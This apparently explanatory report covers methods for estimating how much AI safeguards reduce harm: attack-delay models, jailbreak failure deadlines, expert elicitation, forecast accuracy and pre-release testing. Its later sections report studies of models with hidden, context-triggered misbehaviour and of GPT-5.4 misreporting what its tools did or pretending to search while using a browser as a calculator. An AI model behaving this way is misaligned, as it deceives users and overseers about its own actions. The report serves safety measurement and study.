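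Assuming that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards may also overstate the delay. Real people can skip a request that the assistant refuses, look for the answer elsewhere or ask another company's model. The tests partly offset this by letting testers choose the easiest requests first, which a real novice often couldn't do.

In the model, people also make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from extra ones. Someone who has just found a weakness might collect weeks of answers before the developer repairs it, and the model would then overstate the delay. The researchers recommend setting the number at an upper bound. That is cautious in the tests, because it allows testers more successes between repairs, but it can make the equation's estimate less cautious by lengthening the delay. If the novice in the example makes 40 requests a week instead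 of 20, ten weeks of work involves 400 requests. At an extra hour each, the delay doubles to ten weeks and the estimated reduction rises from 39% to 63%.

Assuming that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes probably makes safeguards look less useful than they are. An AI assistant might also lead to more attempts or increase the damage per success, and a safeguard that keeps people from using it would prevent some of that. The equations omit these effects, as well as the money that safeguards can cost attackers and the added risk of getting caught.

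As in the event-chain models, assuming a fixed number of attempts, here spread evenly over the year, can bias the result in either direction. Deterrence makes the safeguard more effective than the model shows, while news of a weakness may set off a wave of attempts. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let the attacker choose how much effort to spend after the defender has committed to a level of defence. In their model, enough investment deters attack altogether, and they work out the cheapest combination of testing and repair that achieves this. Attackers in the time-cost model can give up partway through an attempt, but they never decide against starting one.

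If the probability of success is right for each attempt, the expected number of successes is the sum of those probabilities, whether or not the attempts are independent. But an average of 0.45 successes a year could mean roughly one every two years or nine together once in twenty years, and a regulator or insurer would care about the difference. If attackers share what they learn, the probabilities rise, and the model understates harm and overstates the delay.

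### When a safeguard suddenly fails

A published jailbreak can suddenly remove most of the delay a safeguard adds. The researchers examined this case with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. In the simulation, attempts begin on random dates. On a chosen day the safeguards stop working, and everyone partway through an attempt continues from where they are, at the pace that AI without safeguards allows. With the researchers' illustrative inputs, annual risk took three months to rise above the acceptable threshold.

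In the simulation, the hypothetical developer has to respond within three months of the failure. It promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within one month of finding that risk will exceed the threshold, which leaves about two months to notice the problem. It therefore has to keep testing after release, for instance by paying outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

In the worked example, the deadline depends heavily on the rate of successes the developer tolerates. Suppose the 5-week delay is spread evenly over the work. Someone who is 12 weeks into a 15-week attempt when the safeguard fails has done the equivalent of eight weeks' work with unrestricted AI, and needs only two more weeks instead of three. If each success counts on the day the attempt ends, the annual rate climbs from 0.45 at the moment of failure to 0.74 ten weeks later. It passes 0.5 after a little over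 two weeks and 0.6 after almost six, so a developer that tolerates 0.6 successes a year could take a month to notice the failure and respond, but that would be too long for one that tolerates 0.5.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. In the worked example, a rush of newcomers would not shorten either deadline, because they would still need ten weeks, but people resuming half-finished attempts would. The researchers call their one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

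In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten the time a system stays compromised without making a compromise less likely. A short repair deadline therefore limits the harm from a failure, but preventing the failure requires finding weaknesses before attackers do. They also prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually close every weakness in a fixed, finite set, if each weakness has a lasting chance of discovery and repairs both work and last. If new features keep adding weaknesses, some may always be open, even if the developer eventually fixes each one.

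How quickly a developer has to respond to a jailbreak also depends on what the jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed scale for jailbreak severity and proposed a draft, which could let developers set shorter deadlines for more severe jailbreaks.

### Using the estimate in a safety case

The researchers built the model to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for much longer than AI developers have. In the AI example, the developer's main claim is that an assistant does not raise the risk from one class of threats above a chosen threshold. The developer first uses tests of dangerous abilities to argue that only one route to harm could raise the risk above the threshold. It then uses the model to argue that the risk from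 that route is low enough now and would stay low enough for at least a month if the safeguards suddenly failed. Finally, it commits to correcting problems within that month and to keeping the safeguards in place.

This kind of threshold is an absolute amount of harm, so the developer needs the baseline as well as the relative reduction. If there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the 5-week delay still prevents 39% of successes, but about 4.5 successes a year remain. Most of the evidence for the model's inputs in the example is expert judgement.

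*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* argues that safety cases for advanced AI differ significantly from established practice in safety-critical industries and are rarely treated as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. The example answers part of this criticism by including continuous testing and a response deadline, but it covers only safeguards on an assistant that the developer hosts itself, against threats that take weeks to carry out.

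The model can also represent other kinds of protection. Better emergency preparation might halve the damage from each successful attack, which would halve expected harm no matter how patient attackers are. Protecting likely targets could lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Unlike a delay, these measures also reduce the harm that people would cause without an AI assistant.

The researchers describe their equations as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise particular care when a safety case depends on its details. They also warn that overly cautious tests amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

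Another difficulty is that cautious tests can understate a safeguard's effect. A developer trying to show that risk is below a threshold has good reason to hire testers who are more skilled than likely attackers. If the testers need five weeks where a novice would need ten, the tests imply a 39% reduction in the worked example, when the true figure is 63%. An insurer that based a discount on the lower figure would give the developer too little credit, so it needs a best estimate with a range as well as the cautious bound.

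## What experts predict, and how well they predict

Models of incidents need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how long attackers will persist or how many of them a safeguard will stop. Analysts usually get these numbers through expert elicitation, a structured process in which each expert gives a best guess and a range. Experts surveyed in several studies have estimated how much safety practices would reduce harm from AI, and researchers can now compare a few related forecasts with what happened.

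### Asking for a number and a range

Murray and colleagues chose the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") to obtain inputs for SaferAI's cyber models. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. For example, an analyst could use IDEA to ask experts what share of successful phishing attacks a new email filter would prevent at companies that install it.

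Each expert first studies the evidence and answers alone, so that nobody copies the most senior person. The answer gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on a number and add a token margin on either side.

Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one before comparing them. A simple method stretches each side of the range in proportion:

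new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

new highest = best + (highest − best) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

If an expert gives a lowest value of 20%, a best value of 40% and a highest value of 55%, with 60% confidence, the 90% range runs from 10% to 62.5%. This range describes epistemic uncertainty, the expert's lack of knowledge about the filter's average effect. It doesn't include the chance variation that makes some years worse than others.

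The experts then discuss their answers. One may have assumed that attackers know about the filter while the rest assumed they don't, and the discussion should clear up misunderstandings like this without forcing anyone to agree. Afterwards each expert revises their answer privately, and the analyst combines the results.

Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate most inputs at about five levels of AI ability. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given test task were the hardest one its AI could solve more than nine times in ten. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, joined the discussions to probe the experts' reasoning. A single risk model could take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

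The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with written reasons, having falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that experts can tell a 40% reduction from a 60% one.

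### Equal weights or weights by performance

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally, as Murray and colleagues did. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

In Cooke's method, experts answer these test questions without looking up the answers. For each one they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile: a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If they judge their own uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below their 5th percentiles, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% above their 95th percentiles. Here are two experts who each answered 20 questions:

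| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert B is overconfident, since eight of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst takes

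2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share of answers in each band and pᵢ is the expected share. The result is 12.4 for expert B, and a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds that value 0.6% of the time. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight at all.

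Suppose A thinks the filter would prevent 30% of attacks and B thinks 70%, and their ranges are equally narrow. Equal weighting gives 50%, while Cooke's weights give about 30%, even without a cutoff. If B's ranges were narrow enough to double B's information score, B would still have only about 1% of the total weight.

The value of weighting experts by their scores on test questions depends on how well those questions measure the relevant skill. Questions about last year's phishing statistics test knowledge of phishing, but perhaps not the ability to foresee how attackers will respond to a new filter. The ideal questions would be about the measured effects of earlier AI safety practices, but few such measurements exist. The main surveys on AI safeguards therefore report medians, averages or percentages that weight every respondent equally.

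### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Early work examined whether practices would help, not how much. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce it, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would.

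These percentages show how many experts agreed, not how large an effect they expected. If 91% of experts think a reporting rule would prevent one incident in twenty, agreement is 91% but the expected reduction is about 5%. The percentages also apply to a scenario close to ideal, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw them.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies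 would keep their models proprietary and guard them against jailbreaks, and that the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% can mean two different percentages:

share of the total risk removed = (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ 1.25 = 68%

share of the added risk removed = (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 89%

The 68% is the relative reduction in all epidemics of this kind. The 89% treats the whole drop as a reduction in the risk that AI adds, which isn't exactly right, because screening orders would also stop some people who never used AI. If screening were strict enough, total risk could fall below 0.3%, and the "share of the added risk" would exceed 100%. Neither reduction can be credited to AI developers alone, since the experts judged both protections together.

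Medians create a further problem, because the person in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of the next. Three imaginary experts can reproduce the study's medians:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Expert's own reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Expert C | 3% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

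Dividing the medians gives a reduction of 68%, but the median expert in this group expects only 20%. With other answers, dividing the medians could understate the expected reduction instead. The analyst can avoid this error by calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median.

GovAI surveyed a much smaller group for its 2026 report on computer worms, with 17 to 21 respondents in each of two waves. It asked about safeguards only in the first wave, which included 13 superforecasters and at most eight cybersecurity experts. Respondents imagined that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the kind of attack code that worms need. They compared two policies with an open release without safeguards. Under one policy, companies keep the AI proprietary and protect it against misuse. Under the other, selected defenders get an unrestricted version four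 months before everyone else.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage. Forecasters disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected little effect. Several thought safeguards would stop mainly low-skilled attackers, while sophisticated groups would get around them or steal the model. Many doubted that defenders could find and repair so many weaknesses in four months.

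The assumptions GovAI gave its respondents limit how far their answers apply. For the proprietary policy, GovAI asked them to assume that five testers could not find a universal jailbreak in a week, but ten could within two months. It also asked them to assume that no freely downloadable model was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. The reduction would be smaller where blocked attackers can switch to a comparable free model.

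The pilot also produced some evidence that experts are more consistent about ratios than about totals. Using the median expert's probability of a $10 billion worm, GovAI calculated expected damage of $2.4 billion a year without further AI progress. When respondents were asked to estimate the damage from all data-destroying worms, the median expert's answer was about $15 billion. GovAI considers this figure implausible because damage from large worms since 2009 has averaged roughly $1 billion a year. But respondents' answers to the two questions implied similar effects from AI. The median expert's probability rose 3.5-fold and the damage estimate about 4.5-fold, while the increases for superforecasters were about 3-fold and 3.3-fold. This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since respondents may have reused the same multiplier, but it does suggest asking experts for proportional changes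 and getting the baseline from another source.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the least specific about safeguards. It reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed every round. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They made each estimate under two scenarios, "business as usual" and a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

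| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The probabilities are averages, which are safer to subtract than medians because the difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences when the same people answer both questions. People who think the risk is high still have more influence on the relative reductions.

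A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows which practices the 44% refers to. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of measures. They also did not ask which mitigations work. Average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, so some experts may have applied the same rough reduction to anything that sounded like mitigation. The figures can still be used to check bolder claims. An analyst who expects one audit rule to cut catastrophic risk by 70% should be able to explain why it would do more than this panel expected from pragmatic efforts as a whole.

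### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Surveys often ask how likely a harm is if governments or companies adopt a practice. A forecaster can answer correctly without estimating the practice's effect, because its adoption is also evidence about other conditions that affect the risk.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very useful to attackers, in which case the annual risk of a major attack is 5%. Otherwise the risk is 0.5%. Suppose also that a safety practice would halve the risk in either case, and that governments are 80% likely to require the practice if AI is very useful to attackers and 20% likely otherwise.

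A forecaster who learns that governments have required the practice should put the chance that AI is very useful to attackers at 50%. The forecast risk is 1.38%, even with the practice in place. Without the requirement, that chance is about 6% and the forecast risk is 0.76%. Both forecasts are right, but comparing them makes the practice appear to raise risk by 80%. Imposing the practice regardless of the danger would cut risk from 1.4% to 0.7%.

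The bias can also make a practice look more effective than it is. Governments that require audits may also be better at policing and public health, just as careful companies may have fewer incidents for reasons unrelated to their safeguards. In the Delphi study, experts may have pictured a world of pragmatic mitigation as one with more cooperative governments in general.

Better wording can remove much of this. A question about audits might read as follows:

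*Suppose that on 1 January a court decision, unrelated to any AI incident, obliges all major developers to commission outside audits. Now suppose that the court decides the other way and developers continue as planned. Everything before that date is the same in both cases. How many incidents would you expect over the next 12 months in each case?*

In the question, adoption results from an unrelated court decision, so experts have no reason to treat it as a sign of danger. The shared history keeps them from imagining scenarios with different pasts, and the description of the alternative makes clear what to compare the audits with. Events after 1 January are left unspecified because the effect of the audits includes later responses, such as attackers switching to another method or developers becoming complacent. Asking each expert for both numbers also makes it possible to calculate the reduction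 that each one predicts.

The biosecurity and worm surveys both held AI's abilities fixed while varying the safeguards, so respondents had no reason to infer that stronger safeguards meant more dangerous AI. But GovAI's description included how well the safeguards would withstand testers, so the answers concern safeguards that meet that standard rather than the effect of a law requiring companies to try. Estimating the law's effect also requires estimating how many companies would meet the standard and what the others would achieve.

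A practice will either be adopted or not, so forecasts of what would happen in each case can't both be checked, however the questions are worded. Forecasters may therefore never learn whether they were right about the practice's effect, as GovAI acknowledged about its own conditional questions. A randomised trial can provide a check because it creates both conditions at the same time.

### A trial that tested the forecasters

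Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models, some of them with their biological safeguards removed.

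Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
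| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference in the trial. This result is directly relevant to estimating how much a safeguard would help, although the trial didn't test one. If AI had raised success from 12% to 27%, a safeguard that made it useless to novices would have prevented 56% of their successes. Given the actual result, the same safeguard would have had no measurable benefit.

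The trial shows clearly that forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it was too small to settle how wrong they were about AI's proportional effect. The observed rates correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI ends at about 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. But the interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI doubling a low success rate.

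The ranking of the forecasters also depends on whether they are judged on the two rates or on the ratio between them. Superforecasters came closest to both observed rates, and virologists did worst. But the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third, which is closer to what happened. The virologists' main error was overestimating novices in general, and dividing one rate by the other cancels part of that error. For estimating a relative reduction, accuracy about the ratio matters more than accuracy about either rate. Parry and colleagues also warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

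The study gives a rough idea of how much weighting forecasters by performance could change an estimate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers had become known and picked the best fifth. This group had ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Before the results, its median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among individuals, since the middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

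Learning the results changed the forecasters' opinions less than the size of their error might suggest. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change may be reasonable, since the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and novices are only one source of deliberate attacks. The forecasts also moved closer together after people had seen the results and one another's answers. That doesn't show the forecasts became more accurate, because people who see the same numbers can converge on the same mistake.

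### Late on capabilities, high on their effects

Experts have tended to predict that AI would reach a given ability later than it did. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, before the institute published their forecasts.

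GovAI's respondents may have made a similar error. They expected AI to enable moderately skilled hackers to write worm-grade attack code around 2030 or slightly later. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. GovAI doesn't think its threshold has been met, partly because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but it now regards the forecasts as conservative.

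Experts expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and to help novices with lab work more than it did. A safeguard estimate based on a forecast of harm in a given year includes both errors, which may partly cancel. Using a forecast that assumes AI has a certain ability removes the timing error, but the forecast may still exaggerate the consequences of that ability.

The institute's own surveys may show such exaggeration. In the first survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI did match them, but when the institute surveyed a new panel for the Active Site trial, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the new panel had a larger share of superforecasters, the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, and safeguards may have improved in the meantime.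 But people may also react more strongly to a hypothetical breakthrough than to a real one. If they do, surveys about hypothetical capabilities will overstate both the added risk and the number of incidents that a safeguard prevents.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and later ones are far more capable, so none of this shows that AI still gives novices little help. After seeing the results, forecasters predicted a success rate with AI of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Experts have predicted the pace of AI progress badly, so those figures could easily be too low.

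### Language models as simulated experts

People who understand both AI and a field like virology are scarce, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for subject experts, and language models as a possible replacement or supplement. It recommends putting the models through the same kind of structured process as people.

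Murray and colleagues gave a language model five detailed expert profiles, including one of a professional who simulates attacks on large companies. Under each profile, the model analysed which abilities an AI would need to solve a given test task. It then estimated the chance that an attack step would succeed with the help of such an AI, and reviewed its estimate for over- and underconfidence. The researchers averaged the five estimates.

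The researchers checked the method in several ways. The model could identify from descriptions which hacking exercises had taken human teams longest. Its estimates generally rose with AI ability and changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the attacker stronger or the defences better. When they described an AI's ability using two different tests of similar skills, the estimated increases in risk differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The estimates also closely followed those of one of two human expert groups.

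*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, reports that simulated experts' probabilities for ransomware attacks on small companies were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. However, the simulated experts varied less among themselves than people did. Their answers also sometimes implied that risk falls when AI can solve harder tasks, whereas the human estimates rose steadily. That is a serious weakness for judging safeguards, because simulated experts that get the direction wrong between two neighbouring levels of AI ability could also get it wrong for a safeguard with a modest effect.

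*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared estimates from panels of language models with those people gave in several earlier elicitations. One came from the workshop in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), where security experts judged how likely attackers were to develop working malware. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI and revised it for AI systems that could solve progressively harder hacking exercises. The estimates differed most for AI that could solve an exercise called "Unbreakable", with the models giving 51–61% and the human groups 30–39%. The experts had noticed that this exercise was easier than its long solving time suggested, while the models may have assumed that the time reflected its difficulty.

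All these comparisons with human panels measure how closely a model agrees with people, which is a poor substitute for accuracy where people are wrong. A language model that perfectly imitated the Active Site forecasters would have repeated their mistaken prediction of 27% success with AI, and the researchers would have counted the match as a good result.

Agreement among language models is even less informative. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% when 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements, because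 the models probably echo similar training data, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations.

A standard formula shows how little a large panel adds when its members make the same errors. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

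independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 are worth about 1.25. Human experts also share errors, as the Active Site forecasts show, but their wider disagreement at least warns the analyst that the answer is uncertain. An analyst who uses the spread among simulated experts as the range for a safeguard's effect will almost certainly make the range too narrow.

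Language models are more useful for work that doesn't require independent opinions. An analyst can run the same elicitation hundreds of times to find ambiguous questions, or to see which assumptions change the answer most, before taking up human experts' time. Trials could establish whether the models can also predict effects. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before trials measure how much AI helps people with cyberattacks. Such a trial could also measure how well safeguards work under test conditions, by giving some participants an AI with safeguards and others the same AI without them. Human and simulated experts could forecast the result, which would then provide the kind of known-answer question that Cooke's method needs to score them.

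## Tests before release and how far they carry over

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on the same tasks with and without a safety practice and compare the incident rates. This comparison is not possible in ordinary use, where only one of the two rates occurs. The hard part is estimating how much of the measured effect will carry over to ordinary use.

### What a controlled comparison measures

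Suppose testers give an AI agent 1,000 tasks in which it could wrongly delete files. It does so in 40 tasks before extra safety training and in 10 afterwards, a relative reduction of 75%. The tasks, tools and instructions are identical, so only the training or chance can explain the difference. When testers can't repeat a situation exactly, as with human users, random assignment serves the same purpose. Active Site used random assignment in its laboratory trial of novices.

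With 40 failures without the practice and ten with it, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 50% to 87%. Testing ten times as many tasks, with the same failure rates, would narrow it to between 69% and 80%. The extra tasks would make the estimate more precise only for the kind of tasks tested.

The 75% is therefore an efficacy figure. The testers chose the tasks, and probably favoured hard ones because failures on ordinary tasks are too rare to count. They kept the practice switched on throughout. They also counted failures rather than incidents, and a file deleted in a test harms nobody. The delays used in the time-cost model come from tests with the same limits. In other fields, effects have often been smaller in ordinary use than in trials.

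### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can calculate an effect for a setting where nobody has run the experiment. They call this property transportability. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can combine the results from Los Angeles with the ages in New York:

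P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and the sum runs over all age groups.

For an AI safety practice, z can stand for the situation the model is in. Suppose the file-deleting agent faces two situations: routine tasks, and tasks blocked by something like a missing permission. The testers made half of their tasks blocked, but the developer's records show that only 5% of tasks in ordinary use are.

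| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Without training | With training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Blocked tasks | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Test (50% blocked) | 10.5 | 2.4 | 77% |
| Ordinary use (5% blocked) | 1.95 | 0.96 | 51% |

The training reduces failures in each situation by as much as it did in the test, yet the overall reduction falls from 77% to 51%. The overall figure is an average of the 80% reduction on blocked tasks and the 20% reduction on other tasks, weighted by each group's share of the failures that occur without training. Blocked tasks make up 5% of ordinary work but 51% of those failures. Weighting by share of tasks instead would give 23%, which is too low.

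### Where reweighting fails

The calculation assumes that the settings differ only in their mix of situations. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions on a causal diagram by drawing an arrow from a marker to every variable whose causes might work differently in the new setting. Reweighting by age is valid only if no marker points at the outcome. If every variable had a marker, nothing could be carried over from the trial. Leaving a marker out requires knowing how the treatment works, which can't be learned from the trial's data.

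A test may also leave out a situation altogether. Suppose 1% of ordinary tasks are of a kind the testers never tried, and the agent fails in 100 out of 1,000 of them with or without the training. The overall reduction is then 33% instead of 51%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common safety interventions can produce this pattern, leaving a model well behaved except in contexts that trigger the bad behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that the prompts presented as teaching material. The resulting hidden misbehaviour disappeared when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than another model, had written the training answers. A developer can't tell whether its own model has hidden misbehaviour without testing the triggering contexts.

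Records may also contain only a stand-in for the factor that matters. Suppose the developer logs how long each task is but not whether anything blocked it. In the test, the training helped more on long tasks because they involved more obstacles, and ordinary tasks turn out to be shorter. If they are shorter because they involve fewer obstacles, reweighting by length may be right. If users have smaller projects with just as many obstacles, the test result should carry over unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. The recorded lengths could look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language skills as a stand-in for age.

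The practice can also change the mix. If the training makes the agent avoid certain tools, the agent may get stuck more often. If the share of blocked tasks rose from 5% to 10%, the failure rate with training would be 1.12 per 1,000 tasks instead of 0.96, and the reduction would be 43%. The developer can't see this change in its existing records, because they come from agents without the training.

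Reweighting test results does not help when the practice works differently in the new setting than it did in the same situation during testing, for example because attackers have learned to get around it. The developer then needs evidence from the new setting.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid guessing the mix by taking test situations from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They picked messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model with fixed instructions then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The researchers used the share of flagged replies as their forecast of the rate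 after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same check on its real replies.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team revised its forecasts after the model's release to include an improvement to the simulation, but froze them before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

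The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which they never elicited from any of the models, so they predicted no change. That is a real failing in a test, but without extremism the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, so the simulation's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest.

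Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

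Reusing the old rates also did well on the researchers' main measure of accuracy, which scores forecasts by how probable they made the observed counts. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. The frozen forecasts had looked slightly better than the old rates until the team corrected a transcription error. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best. However, the old rates can't help estimate the effect of a practice, because reusing them assumes that the practice does nothing.

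OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulation used to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. Its best forecast was that the model would misreport what its tools had done in 198 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most forecasts were much closer, and the median error was 1.5-fold.

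To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between these replies and its real ones must come from the simulated environment. Comparing its replies to its own users with its replies to the previous model's users then shows the effect of changes in what people ask. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. A perfect environment would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the version ChatGPT used, and say they have since fixed this.

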